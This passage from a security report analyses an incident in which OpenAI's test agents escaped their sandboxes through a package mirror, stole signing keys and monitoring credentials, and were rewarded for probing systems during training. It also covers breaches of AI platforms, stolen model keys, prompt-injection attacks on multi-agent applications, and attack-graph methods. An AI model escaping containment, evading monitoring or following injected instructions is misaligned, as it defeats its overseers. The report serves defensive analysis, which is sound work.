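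A route through a complicated program rarely depends on one particular flaw. Suppose the mirror has five undiscovered flaws that would each let an agent out, and the agents have a 30% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find at least one is 83%. Fixing one flaw reduces it only to 76%, whereas disconnecting the sandboxes from the mirror removes that route.

The agents had also changed, and repairing the mirror did not undo that. Some of the agents that built the new message board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the internet access were available. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned rewards.

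### Independent prevention, detection and mitigation

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. The mirror had weakened all three. It gave agents a way around the network block, and control of it helped them reach the monitoring tool's credentials. It also made the clean-up harder, because agents had stolen the key that the mirror used to sign administrators' credentials. Deleting a fake administrator account would not have kept them out while that key still worked.

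Agents that can save their progress can get past independent controls one at a time, like the attacker in Lohn's model, who has to break each defence only once. OpenAI's claim that a group of agents must get past all the controls simultaneously doesn't hold for such agents. The message board gave agents something close to saved progress, because later runs could start with the tools and credentials that earlier runs had left behind. Independent controls therefore also need a clean-up that removes every foothold, including stolen keys.

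On July 20, OpenAI blocked the research sandboxes' access to the mirror, and it later removed the mirror from that environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with network limits at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. Some of these workloads can still use a shared, centrally controlled service that provides web pages. That service needs the same scrutiny, because in May agents used it to reach Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further internet access.

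### What the disabled safeguards limit

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards its customers' agents have. The missing safeguards included filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, instructions to stay within bounds, and a judge model.

After the incident, OpenAI tested some of them. The harness and instructions from its coding agent Codex could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. The judge model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own products against an attack it already understood.

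The incident is therefore evidence about the controls that were running, such as the containers, the network block and the monitoring, but it doesn't show how often a customer's agent would behave this way or whether a full set of runtime controls would have failed. Any attacker who got inside a sandbox could also have used the mirror to get out, and a criminal's agents wouldn't have OpenAI's production safeguards.

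### What customers entrusted to AI platforms

Most companies also depend on services they share with other customers. An application that calls an AI model needs a key for that model, and developers often store the key with the platform that hosts the application. The platform keeps it in an environment variable, a setting passed to the application when it starts. A breach at the platform can expose the keys of many customers at once.

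In October 2026, this happened repeatedly. Writing for Google-owned Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) listed nine incidents in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*. Infobae reported at least 14 by early November, and the list later grew to 15. In every public account, the attackers were looking for environment variables, especially keys to AI models.

The hosting company Railway has published one of the most detailed accounts of this kind of breach. Railway built many customers' software on the same virtual machine, with each build meant to be isolated from the rest (TechRadar, *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*). An attacker exploited an unknown flaw to read files outside one build and found a credential there. Railway had intended the credential for routine tasks such as uploading container images, but an internal system also accepted it, which exposed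 a copy of Railway's source code. Using the code, the attacker found a configuration mistake and then reached a machine that could decrypt customers' variables (iTnews, *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*).

Railway isolated its builds and encrypted its stored variables, but both protections depended on the same internal systems. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Incident Report* that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The attacker also took tokens, including GitHub tokens, for the linked accounts of 1,852 users.

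How a platform stores keys can limit such a loss. In April 2026, an attacker got into Vercel, another hosting company, through an outside AI tool that an employee used. Moyo (2026) reports in *Vercel data breach exposes SA developer community* that the attacker reached ordinary environment variables, but that Vercel had no evidence of access to those that customers had marked as "sensitive", which it stores in a form that people can't read back.

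#### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

On October 6, Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered that an attacker had used its internal credentials to reach secrets that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs. On October 24, an attacker got in again through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and ran an unauthorised job that exposed more customer data (Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

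Across the two breaches, the attackers reached billing records. For a few customers, they also reached secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). 杨 (2026) adds in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts and answers passing through its main inference service had leaked.

The breach also affected people who had never chosen Fireworks. The workspace company Notion had used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant, and transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were exposed. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first told the company on November 2 that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks on November 4. On November 6,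 Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have accessed customer data. Deleting the data had no effect on copies the attackers already held. Cursor was also a Fireworks customer. Infobae noted that the two companies' first statements didn't confirm any link to the attack on Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's November 13 report later traced that attack to a key that Fireworks had exposed.

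### How thieves used the keys

Read and McCarthy tracked two companies' keys that had leaked in one of the platform breaches. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request, during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For the next few days, a small program used each key to make between 14 and 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

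Heavy use of one key began after four days. Over 30 hours, the attacker made about 800,000 requests through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, and about 90% of them succeeded. The other key appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, where a single address made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, according to Infobae. The use of both keys probably cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

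The owners could have prevented nearly all of this use by revoking the keys within the first four days. But the platform was already using both keys heavily, so a few dozen extra requests a day would have been hard to notice from the total alone. A request from an unfamiliar home internet address was a clearer sign. Fireworks also warned customers that deleting a key from a platform doesn't revoke it. The customer has to revoke it with the company that issued it.

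Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and as much as $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Greig reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave others to resell the access. Railway estimated that thieves used $740,000 worth of AI services with its customers' keys. Amazon and Google began refunding victims, but the model gateway OpenRouter refused. Railway promised to cover losses that providers didn't refund. That promise shifts the cost to the company best placed to prevent another breach, much as liability does in Varian's model.

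### No single flaw or culprit

The platforms gave different explanations for how the attackers got in. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen or misused credentials. Railway traced its breach to its build system, Warp suspected an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. Read and McCarthy found no flaw or dependency that linked all the incidents.

It also hasn't been established that a single group was responsible. Fireworks attributed its breaches to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, but Google has linked LLMjacking to many groups in several regions. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents, but different attackers could each have used one. The same program tested both keys that Wiz followed, but those keys came from the same breach, so this doesn't connect the platforms.

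OpenCode and CommandCode said the attackers wanted the keys for distillation, or training one model on another model's answers. Railway suspects the same but hasn't confirmed it. A market for stolen access would be enough to explain why several groups attacked similar companies in the same month. Even if the breaches were independent of each other, each platform was a common cause of failure for its customers. A single breach led Zeabur to announce that it would shut down.

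## Mapping dependencies and finding the routes that matter

During the platform breaches of October 2026, customers had to work out quickly which of their keys each platform held and what those keys gave access to. An operator can do much of that work in advance. The simplest method requires only a list of components. Others also require a description of how failures combine, and the most detailed require a probability for each failure.

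Take the developer in the running example, and suppose that they also use the agent's extension in their code editor, which updates it from a marketplace. A route is a smallest combination of failures that is enough for an attacker to reach the goal, in this case the developer's keys. Suppose there are four:

- **Front route:** the rule filter, the judge and the sandbox all fail.
- **Token route:** an attacker steals the publishing token, and an automatic update installs the malicious release.
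- **Dependency route:** the project includes a malicious dependency, and the developer's settings allow its install script to run outside the sandbox.
- **Marketplace route:** an attacker alters the marketplace's cache, and an automatic update installs the altered extension.

An attack succeeds along a route only if every failure on that route occurs. For instance, a stolen publishing token does not harm a developer whose agent never installs the malicious release.

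### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the packages in a program, usually with their versions. A tool produces it by reading the program's dependency lists, then finding the libraries that each dependency needs, and so on. When someone announces that a release is malicious, a company can search its inventories instead of asking every team what it has installed.

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its packages, so *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes an agent bill of materials that also lists the model and its version, a digital fingerprint of the system prompt, and the version and permissions of each MCP server. Customers can't fingerprint a closed model's weights, so the provider would issue a signed certificate tying the model's name to a particular version of its service. The proposal isn't yet a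 ratified standard.

For the running example, this inventory would list the agent, its libraries and the project's dependencies, but not who can change the product. It has no field for the vendor's publishing token, the marketplace's cache or the automatic update setting, which are the only things that matter on the token and marketplace routes. It also doesn't record how failures combine. The filter and the judge would be two separate entries, with nothing to show that an attacker on the front route has to beat both.

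### Attack trees

An attack tree adds that structure. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) credits the security expert Bruce Schneier with the idea. An analyst starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into smaller and smaller steps. Each split is either an OR, where any one step is enough, or an AND, where the attacker needs all of them. In the running example, the top of the tree is an OR with four branches, one for each route, and each branch is an AND.

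The analyst can then estimate what each step at the bottom of the tree would cost the attacker, and work upwards. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. This gives the cheapest route and its total cost. With the costs used earlier, that is the token route at 15 units, compared with 120 for the front route.

This sum is wrong when one step serves two purposes, as in LiteLLM's malicious October release, which needed two engineers' tokens. Suppose each token takes 10 units of effort to steal. A tree with a separate branch for each gives a total of 20. But the attacker got both through the organisation owner's token. If stealing that one took 10 units and the rest was easy, the whole attack took about 10, and requiring a third engineer's approval might not have made it any harder.

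### Attack graphs

An attack graph avoids this double counting because it includes each step only once, however many other steps depend on it. MulVAL, an open-source tool first published in 2005, builds such graphs automatically. It needs two kinds of input. Facts describe the system, such as which programs run on which machine and which known flaws they have. Rules describe what an attacker can do, in the form "if all these conditions hold, then this follows". For the running example, the rules could be:

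1. If an attacker steals the publishing token, a malicious release is available.
2. If an attacker alters the marketplace's cache, a malicious release is available.
3. If a malicious release is available and the agent updates automatically, the attacker gets the keys.
4. If the project has a malicious dependency and its install script may run outside the sandbox, the attacker gets the keys.
5. If the filter, the judge and the sandbox all fail, the attacker gets the keys.

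MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The result is a graph of every way to reach the goal. Each rule is an AND, because it needs all its conditions. Each conclusion is an OR, because any rule that leads to it is enough. With one letter for each failure (F for the filter, J for the judge, S for the sandbox, T for the token, M for the marketplace, U for the update, D for the dependency and I for the install script), the graph reduces to:

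keys = (F and J and S) or (D and I) or (U and (T or M))

Most attack-graph tools are built on the assumption that attackers never lose an ability they have gained. This keeps the calculation fast, but attackers can lose abilities, for example when a vendor revokes a stolen token. Podder and colleagues drop the assumption by treating the attack as a planning problem, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. This makes it much harder, in the worst case, to find out whether any route exists, so they rely on planning programs that are fast on typical problems.

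Their tool, designed for computer networks, then searches for changes that leave the attacker no plan or make the easiest plan harder. It offers several sets of changes because administrators often can't estimate beforehand what each change would cost. The same model covers which machines can connect to each other, so an administrator can check that a proposed defence won't cut off something the organisation needs.

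### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a smallest set of failures whose prevention leaves the attacker no route. It has to include at least one failure from every route, which makes the blocking sets of the running example easy to work out:

- To block the front route, the defender has to prevent the failure of the filter, the judge or the sandbox (three choices).
- To block the dependency route, they have to keep out the malicious dependency or stop its install script (two choices).
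- To block the token and marketplace routes, they have to stop the harmful automatic update, or else prevent both the token theft and the change to the cache (two choices).

That gives 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, blocking sets. The formula is the earlier one with every "and" and "or" swapped:

blocked = (F or J or S) and (D or I) and (U or (T and M))

Here each letter means that the defender prevents that failure. The six smallest blocking sets have three members, and all include the automatic update, as in {judge, install script, automatic update}. The other six have four members because they replace the automatic update with both the token and the cache. No pair of measures is enough, because the front, dependency and token routes have no failure in common.

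The term "minimal cut set" has two meanings in the literature. In texts on fault trees, which engineers use to analyse accidents, it means a smallest set of failures that causes the accident. In some papers on attack graphs, it means a smallest set of defences that stops the attack.

| Meaning | Fault-tree texts | Some attack-graph papers |
|---|---|---|
| Route: enough failures for the attacker to succeed | Minimal cut set | Attack path |
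| Blocking set: enough prevention to stop the attacker | Minimal path set | Minimal cut set |

Someone who mixes these up could take a list of ways to break into a system for a list of ways to protect it.

### Probabilities and the importance of each component

A probabilistic graph needs a probability for each basic failure, and some account of which failures depend on each other. From these an analyst can calculate the total risk and how much of it depends on each component. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

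- each of the three runtime controls misses 10% of harmful actions;
- there is a 2% chance that someone steals the token and a 1% chance that someone alters the marketplace's cache;
- there is a 3% chance that the project includes a malicious dependency and a 20% chance that its install script may run outside the sandbox;
- there is a 50% chance that an automatic update installs a malicious release before anyone withdraws it. (The earlier example treated this as certain.)

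The front route then has a probability of 0.1% and the dependency route 0.6%. The token and marketplace routes aren't independent because both need the update, so the analyst has to handle that shared step separately. The chance that at least one malicious release is available is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%. Half of that, 1.49%, is the chance that one of these two routes succeeds. The total is 1 − 0.999 × 0.994 × 0.9851, or about 2.18%.

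To rank the components, the analyst sets each failure's probability to zero in turn and recalculates:

| Failure the defender prevents completely | Remaining risk | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful automatic update | 0.70% | 68% |
| Token theft | 1.20% | 45% |
| Malicious dependency, or its install script | 1.59% | 27% |
| Altered marketplace cache | 1.69% | 22% |
| Failure of the filter, the judge or the sandbox | 2.08% | 4% |

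The reductions in the total add up to more than 100% because preventing any one failure on a route removes the whole route. A component's failure rate is a poor guide to its importance. The filter fails five times as often as the token, yet making the filter perfect lowers the total by only a tenth as much as protecting the token perfectly.

However, the ranking is sensitive to the invented figures. If the chance of a malicious dependency were 8% instead of 3%, preventing it would help more than preventing the harmful update. If the attacker could make 20 different attempts on the runtime controls, the front route's probability would rise to about 2%, and perfecting any one of those controls would rank first.

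### Attack graphs for multi-agent applications

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to multi-agent applications. Their facts describe which agents take user input, how agents pass data to each other, which tools and models they use, and which safeguards are missing. The flaws come from a database of known attacks on particular models, which had 44 records covering 37 model versions. The researchers drew these records from three papers and their own attacks.

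They tried this on two applications. One was a trip planner with three agents running in sequence. An attacker inserted an instruction into the user's request. The instruction led the second agent to a malicious website, and the third agent then sent the traveller to a dangerous place. The other was an email assistant with five agents. The attacker's first email made it reveal its internal instructions. The second made it search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with details of them.

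The graphs included every attack that Gandhi and colleagues had demonstrated, but the researchers had written the rules to describe those attacks. The case studies therefore show that MulVAL can represent attacks on agents, but they don't show that it would find an attack for which nobody had written a rule.

Their risk scores start from measured success rates, where the database has them. The program multiplies the scores of all the conditions that a step needs, and keeps the highest score when several steps lead to the same result. In the running example, keeping only the highest would give 1%, the probability of the token route alone, which is less than half the total risk. Multiplying the scores also treats the conditions as independent, which is doubtful because every agent in both applications ran on GPT-4o mini, so a trick that fools one may well fool the next.

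The rules and facts contain no packages, registries or build steps. If someone stole the publishing token for the software the trip planner is built on, the planner's graph wouldn't change. MulVAL lets an analyst add suitable rules, but the analyst has to think of them first.

### Conditions that every route shares

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a different goal, in which many agents carry out the same destructive instruction. Six conditions must always hold:

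- A hidden rule is present in the agents.
- The rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- Something triggers it.
- The agents have the authority to act.
- A valuable target is within their reach.
- Detection and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The attack also has to reach enough agents, and Matsuoka describes three ways it can. A widely used release can contain the rule, and a broadcast message can trigger it later. An attacker can plant the rule in the agents' memory or settings after release and then broadcast the trigger. Or agents can pass the attack on to each other.

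A defender can block the attack by preventing any one of the six conditions. Otherwise, the defender can stop both trigger broadcasts and spread between agents, or all three of compromised releases, planting after release, and spread between agents. Matsuoka calls these blocking sets "cut sets". Scanning releases alone is not enough, because an attacker can still plant the rule after release.

Every route in Matsuoka's model depends on the same six conditions, whereas the running example has no blocking set with a single member. This difference comes from what the analyst chose to include. All four routes in the running example end with the keys leaving the developer's machine, but the graph omits that step. If the analyst added it to every route, stopping the keys from leaving would be a blocking set with one member. The method can only be used to find defences at steps in the graph.

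#### Agents that infect each other

Matsuoka's graph uses no probabilities, but a separate calculation shows how an attack could spread in loops. Imagine two kinds of agent. On average, each infected agent of the first kind infects 0.75 others of its own kind and 0.40 of the second. Each infected agent of the second kind infects 0.55 of the first and 0.45 of its own. Within either kind alone, the infection would die out, because each case leads to fewer than one new case. Together, though, it grows by about 9% per generation, because the two kinds keep reinfecting each other. If a and d are the rates within each kind (both below 1), and b and c are the rates between them, growth requires that

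b × c > (1 − a)(1 − d)

In this case 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. Matsuoka invented the four rates to illustrate the point, so they aren't evidence about real agents. The inequality is still useful as a warning that two groups of agents can each look safe in separate tests.

Matsuoka found no public case, up to August 5, 2026, of an attack going through the whole chain. The individual steps have occurred in experiments or incidents, but Matsuoka warns that this doesn't show that the full chain would work, or that each step would succeed as often when an attacker combined them.

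### Failures passed from agent to agent

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) consider banks whose agents use each other's output. They draw an arrow from each agent to the agents that depend on it. If an agent fails its safety test, the system suspends every agent the arrows lead to from there, directly or through other agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this suspends all the agents downstream of a failure and no others.

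In a simulation of 17 agents, an agent that places trades fails. The system suspends six others, and the remaining ten keep working. Two of the six also take data directly from a healthy agent, but one bad source is enough for the system to suspend them.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's system also gives each agent a risk score, adding 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each suspended one. They set these penalties by hand, and the values would affect which agents get suspended if suspension depended on the scores. For example, three suspended agents upstream would count the same as one failed agent. They therefore base suspension only on the arrows and use the scores to show how serious each case is, so the proof holds whatever the penalties are.

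Because this graph has no AND steps, an agent that checks its input carefully gets suspended along with one that accepts anything. That caution would have been useful in late June. If OpenAI had treated its package mirror as a failed component then, this rule would have suspended every evaluation that depended on it.

### A risk score from hand-set values

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, aim to put a number on the risk that remains along a route. They multiply how often the threat occurs by how reachable and how exploitable the route is, how severe the outcome would be and how much the damage could grow. They then divide by K, which measures the controls:

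K = chance of catastrophe without the controls / chance of catastrophe with them

They calculate both chances with a model in which the system moves at random between states such as "compromised", "detected" and "contained". Controls that aren't on a route don't affect its K, so a judge model rightly leaves the token route's K unchanged.

For a warehouse robot, K is about 1.5 and the risk score is 2,563,283. For a banking agent, K is about 1.3 and the score is 966,412. These scores are misleadingly precise, because Karim and colleagues used default values that they hadn't calibrated against real systems. They say that the scores have no units and are useful only for comparison. They also ran 5,000 simulations for each case, and 5% of the robot's scores were above 6.8 million. The simulations show how uncertainty about the inputs affects the score, but not whether the inputs are realistic.

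The four agent-specific models differ in how much of their input comes from measurement:

| Model | Measured | Set by hand or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Success rates of some attacks on particular models | The rules, and the number of connections as a stand-in for impact |
| Matsuoka | None | The conditions on each route and the rates of spread |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | None | The 17 agents, their connections, scores and penalties |
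| Karim and colleagues | None in the two cases | All the inputs to the risk scores |

None of them measured how often attackers steal publishing tokens or alter packages. The most useful results from Matsuoka and from Narayanan and Nagaraj depend only on how the parts are connected, so they don't need such figures.

### Where research on agent security is concentrated

An analyst who builds a graph from published research will also inherit its gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorted 116 papers, published up to April 2026, by the part of the system they deal with. A paper could count towards more than one part, which gave 144 entries in all:

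| Part of the system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Underlying model | 32 |
| Tool use | 27 |
| Memory | 25 |
| Planning and reasoning | 22 |
| Coordination between agents | 15 |
| Ecosystem, including packages and MCP servers | 12 |
| Governance | 11 |

The ecosystem, where three of the running example's four routes begin, is the subject of 8% of the entries. Much of that work concerns MCP servers, and very little of it covers build pipelines and registries.

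The survey also sorted attacks by how long they take to do harm. Only one ecosystem entry concerned attacks that carry over between sessions, and none concerned attacks that lie dormant until triggered. The survey found no published defence for either kind. Across all seven parts, 7 of the 28 combinations of part and timescale had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those.

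One person sorted the papers, and the survey doesn't claim that any count is accurate to better than one paper either way. More importantly, its search left out most company advisories and conference talks. It therefore missed the kind of company incident report that contains most of what is known about the attacks on Cline, LiteLLM, TanStack and Cursor. So the survey shows that academic researchers have neglected the ecosystem, but not that nobody has studied it.

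The survey's seven-part division can also hide connections. The survey argues that a defence in one part can't detect an attack in another, but its proof covers only attacks that leave no trace in the part where the defence operates. Attacks often do leave a trace there. For example, a malicious dependency belongs to the ecosystem, but a sandbox around tool use can still stop its install script from sending out the keys. An analyst who applied the survey's argument to every attack would leave that protection out of the graph.

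### Counting unknown flaws

MulVAL's usual input is a list of known flaws. If a system has none, the graph is empty and the system looks safe, even though someone may discover a flaw tomorrow. In 2010, Lingyu Wang, Sushil Jajodia and colleagues proposed k-zero-day safety to address this. A zero-day is a flaw that the defender doesn't yet know about. The analyst assumes that any component an attacker can reach might have one, then counts how many different zero-days each route would need, without having to estimate probabilities. The smallest count is k, and a higher k is better.

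The same flaw counts only once, even if it disables several defenses. In the running example, the front route needs three zero-days if the filter, the judge and the sandbox each have to fail separately, but only one if a single flaw in the harness would disable all three.

The other routes may need none. The dependency route only requires an attacker to publish a malicious package and somebody to include it in the project. An attacker can also find a publishing token that someone exposed by accident. So k is 0 for this developer, and a fourth runtime control would leave it at 0. The same was true of several real attacks. The TanStack attacker combined three publicly known weaknesses, and the attacker who published LiteLLM's malicious October release started from an exposed key.

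The measure treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find, which is a growing weakness. AI has made it much easier to search for flaws, so a system with a k of 1 is less safe now than it was in 2010. OpenAI's test agents found one flaw after another in the same package mirror. k also depends on how complete the graph is, because it doesn't count flaws in components missing from the graph.

### Missing and changing connections

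Small changes to the running example's graph can change the results. So far, one event has represented automatic updates to both the agent and its editor extension. If each has its own setting, a defender who controls one still has to control the other. The four routes then have no failures in common, and there are 24 blocking sets, each with four members. The automatic update was in every smallest blocking set only because the analyst treated two settings as one. A company can make that assumption true by enforcing a single update policy for both.

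The graph may also be missing a route. For example, a project's settings might contain a malicious hook, and the developer might accept the trust prompt. This fifth route shares no failure with the other four, so the smallest blocking sets grow from three members to four, and every set that previously looked sufficient leaves this route open.

A step that is too specific can also mislead. A vendor might replace its long-lived publishing token with short-lived identity tokens and delete the token route from its graph. But the TanStack attacker published malicious packages without stealing a long-lived token. "An attacker publishes a malicious release" would be a safer step to draw, with token theft and a poisoned cache as two ways to achieve it.

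Even a correct graph goes out of date. An agent can add a package during a task, and each update can bring in new libraries. Podder and colleagues note that most attack-graph tools make it hard to reuse an old graph after a change. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose rescanning each agent's configuration on a schedule and whenever someone changes it, and suspending an agent when its underlying model changes. This works for declared connections, but the agents in OpenAI's tests created their own connection by leaving messages in the mirror, and no configuration file would have listed it.

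### Conclusions that need only the shape

Some of the ranking in the running example holds even if an analyst trusts only the connections and none of the probabilities. Preventing the harmful update lowers the risk at least as much as preventing the token theft, because every route that uses the token also needs the update. The same goes for the marketplace's cache. Preventing the malicious dependency and stopping its install script are equally effective, since both remove the same route. A perfect runtime control removes only the front route, however often the others fail.

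Ranking the update, the dependency and the runtime controls by importance requires probabilities, which the graph's shape doesn't provide. An analyst who has only guesses learns more by working out how far a guess would have to change to alter the ranking, as with the 8% chance of a malicious dependency.

The connections are also uncertain, but mistakes in them affect some conclusions more than others. If the analyst finds that a set of defences leaves the token route open, discovering more routes can't close it, so the defences are still inadequate. But if the defences seem to block every route, one undiscovered route that they don't block would make that conclusion wrong. An incomplete graph can therefore show that a system is unsafe, provided the open route is real, but not that it is safe.

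## Which measures strengthen the weakest point

Before a malicious release can steal a developer's keys, someone has to publish it, a registry has to deliver it, and a machine has to install and run it. Different measures block different steps:

| Step | Measure | What the measure still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the release | Trusted publishing, staged publishing | Everyone who can change the release workflow; the maintainer who approves the release |
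| Passing it off as a normal build | Provenance attestations, reproducible builds | The source code |
| Replacing a version the user has chosen | Lockfiles, hash pins | The chosen version; the program that checks the hash |
| Running code during installation | Disabled install scripts | Code that runs later |
| Reaching users before anyone notices | Delays before installing new releases | Other people to find the attack in time |
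| Using the keys and sending them out | Narrow credentials, network limits | The services the agent may still use |

### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing, which Cline adopted after its incident, replaces the long-lived token with a short-lived credential for one workflow in one repository. npm revoked all its old long-lived tokens in December 2025, but maintainers could still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login factor, as The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) points out. In July 2026, npm began phasing out the most sensitive uses of these tokens.

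*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted 4,229 malicious versions of existing npm packages between April 2023 and September 2026. Attackers published 119 of them, or 3%, through the project's own trusted publisher. That share doesn't show how well trusted publishing works, because npm offered it only for the last 14 months of that period and many packages never adopted it.

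The security of trusted publishing also depends on everyone who can change the release workflow. On September 9, 2026, an attacker who could already edit the source code of dforge-mcp, an MCP server, rewrote its release workflow to publish automatically. The malicious version was the latest on npm for 36 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

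With staged publishing, the workflow uploads a new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it (GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026)). Approval requires a second login factor and, since September, has to wait for a malware scan. Under this system, TanStack's attacker could probably have uploaded malicious versions to the queue but not reached users. However, staged publishing is optional, and a maintainer who expects a release may approve a malicious one without looking closely.

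The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with a strong second factor, the most secure route for many projects. This avoids the complexity of a pipeline but relies more on the maintainer's account and computer. In March 2026, attackers hijacked the axios lead maintainer's account and used it to publish malicious releases.

### Abandoned names in npm's trusted publishing

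npm's version of trusted publishing had a flaw of its own. A maintainer told npm which repository could publish a package, and npm recorded the repository's name. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could often register the old name and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million downloads a month between them, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

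GitHub gives each repository a permanent number as well as a name, and the identity token already contained that number, but npm didn't check it. On April 23, GitHub (2026) announced a fix for the same weakness in logins to cloud services. Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2.

A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the permanent number. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether this also protects projects that had published before the change. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package and doesn't know whether anyone has used it in a real attack. Bloom also reports the same weakness in npm's connection to GitLab, another code-hosting service.

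A release published this way would have had a valid provenance attestation naming the attacker's repository. A user could have detected this by comparing that name with the project's real repository, unless the attacker had taken over a name the project was known by.

### What an attestation proves

Most of the tooling for attestations comes from three projects. in-toto defines the format, Sigstore signs attestations with short-lived keys and records the signatures in a public log, and SLSA defines levels for how well a build system protects the process. At SLSA's Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the attestation. Level 3 also requires that builds can't interfere with each other or reach the signing key.

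SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the signatures in the TanStack attack on npm were valid but the build system didn't meet SLSA Level 3, and that meeting it would have prevented the cache poisoning. This contradicts *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), which describes the attack as the first on npm with valid Level 3 provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2.

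Even Level 3 wouldn't have exposed the malicious dforge-mcp release. The attestation accurately recorded the repository, the workflow and the attacker's change to the code. The security company CloudSEK, which investigated the attack, wrote that provenance attests "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest".

As the Cline case suggested, attestations can still expose an attacker who has only a publishing token. pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, has an optional policy that blocks a version if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier version's. Santos-Grueiro tested this policy on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. It flagged 17, all from packages that had published such evidence before. But the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those by adding their own evidence, because the policy checks only the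 kind of evidence.

The same policy stopped pnpm from installing 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One old release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. A maintainer had published it by hand to fix a security flaw. Santos-Grueiro found 994 public code repositories that had made an exception for that release.

SLSA also recommends the independent rebuilds described earlier, which check that a package matches its source. They would not have helped against the August 2026 attack on keyv, a widely used caching library, because the attacker took over the account behind it and put malicious code in the source itself. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the attack spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.

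### Pins that hold back fixes

A project can accept any compatible new version of a library, or pin it to one exact version. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, usually with a hash, a fingerprint of the package's contents. If someone alters a package without changing its version number, the hash no longer matches.

Pinning only the libraries a project names directly is much weaker, because those libraries may still accept new versions of their own dependencies. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of updates for a large sample of npm projects. In small projects, pinning direct dependencies reduced the number of packages that could update automatically, but it increased that number in projects with more than about 498 dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample. The researchers attribute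 the increase to how npm resolves version conflicts, because npm can install several versions of the same package side by side.

Pinning also raised the average number of known vulnerabilities per project from 2.13 to 2.70. This assumes that nobody updates the pinned versions by hand. A team that updates them regularly would do better, but many teams don't. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) studied projects that use the 500 most popular libraries in Maven, a registry for Java. More than 60% used an outdated version when a compatible newer one existed. Updating would have reduced known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and added some in 3%.

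He and colleagues found that pinning is more effective when the right packages do it. If 100 well-chosen npm packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update promptly, an average malicious update would spread nearly 30% less. If npm let those packages pass their complete lockfiles on to their users, the reduction could reach 75%. These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that reviewers catch every malicious update immediately.

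Pinning may cover only part of what an agent runs. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) notes that a pinned plug-in can still connect to a remote MCP server whose owner can change its answers at any time.

### Plugin4Shell

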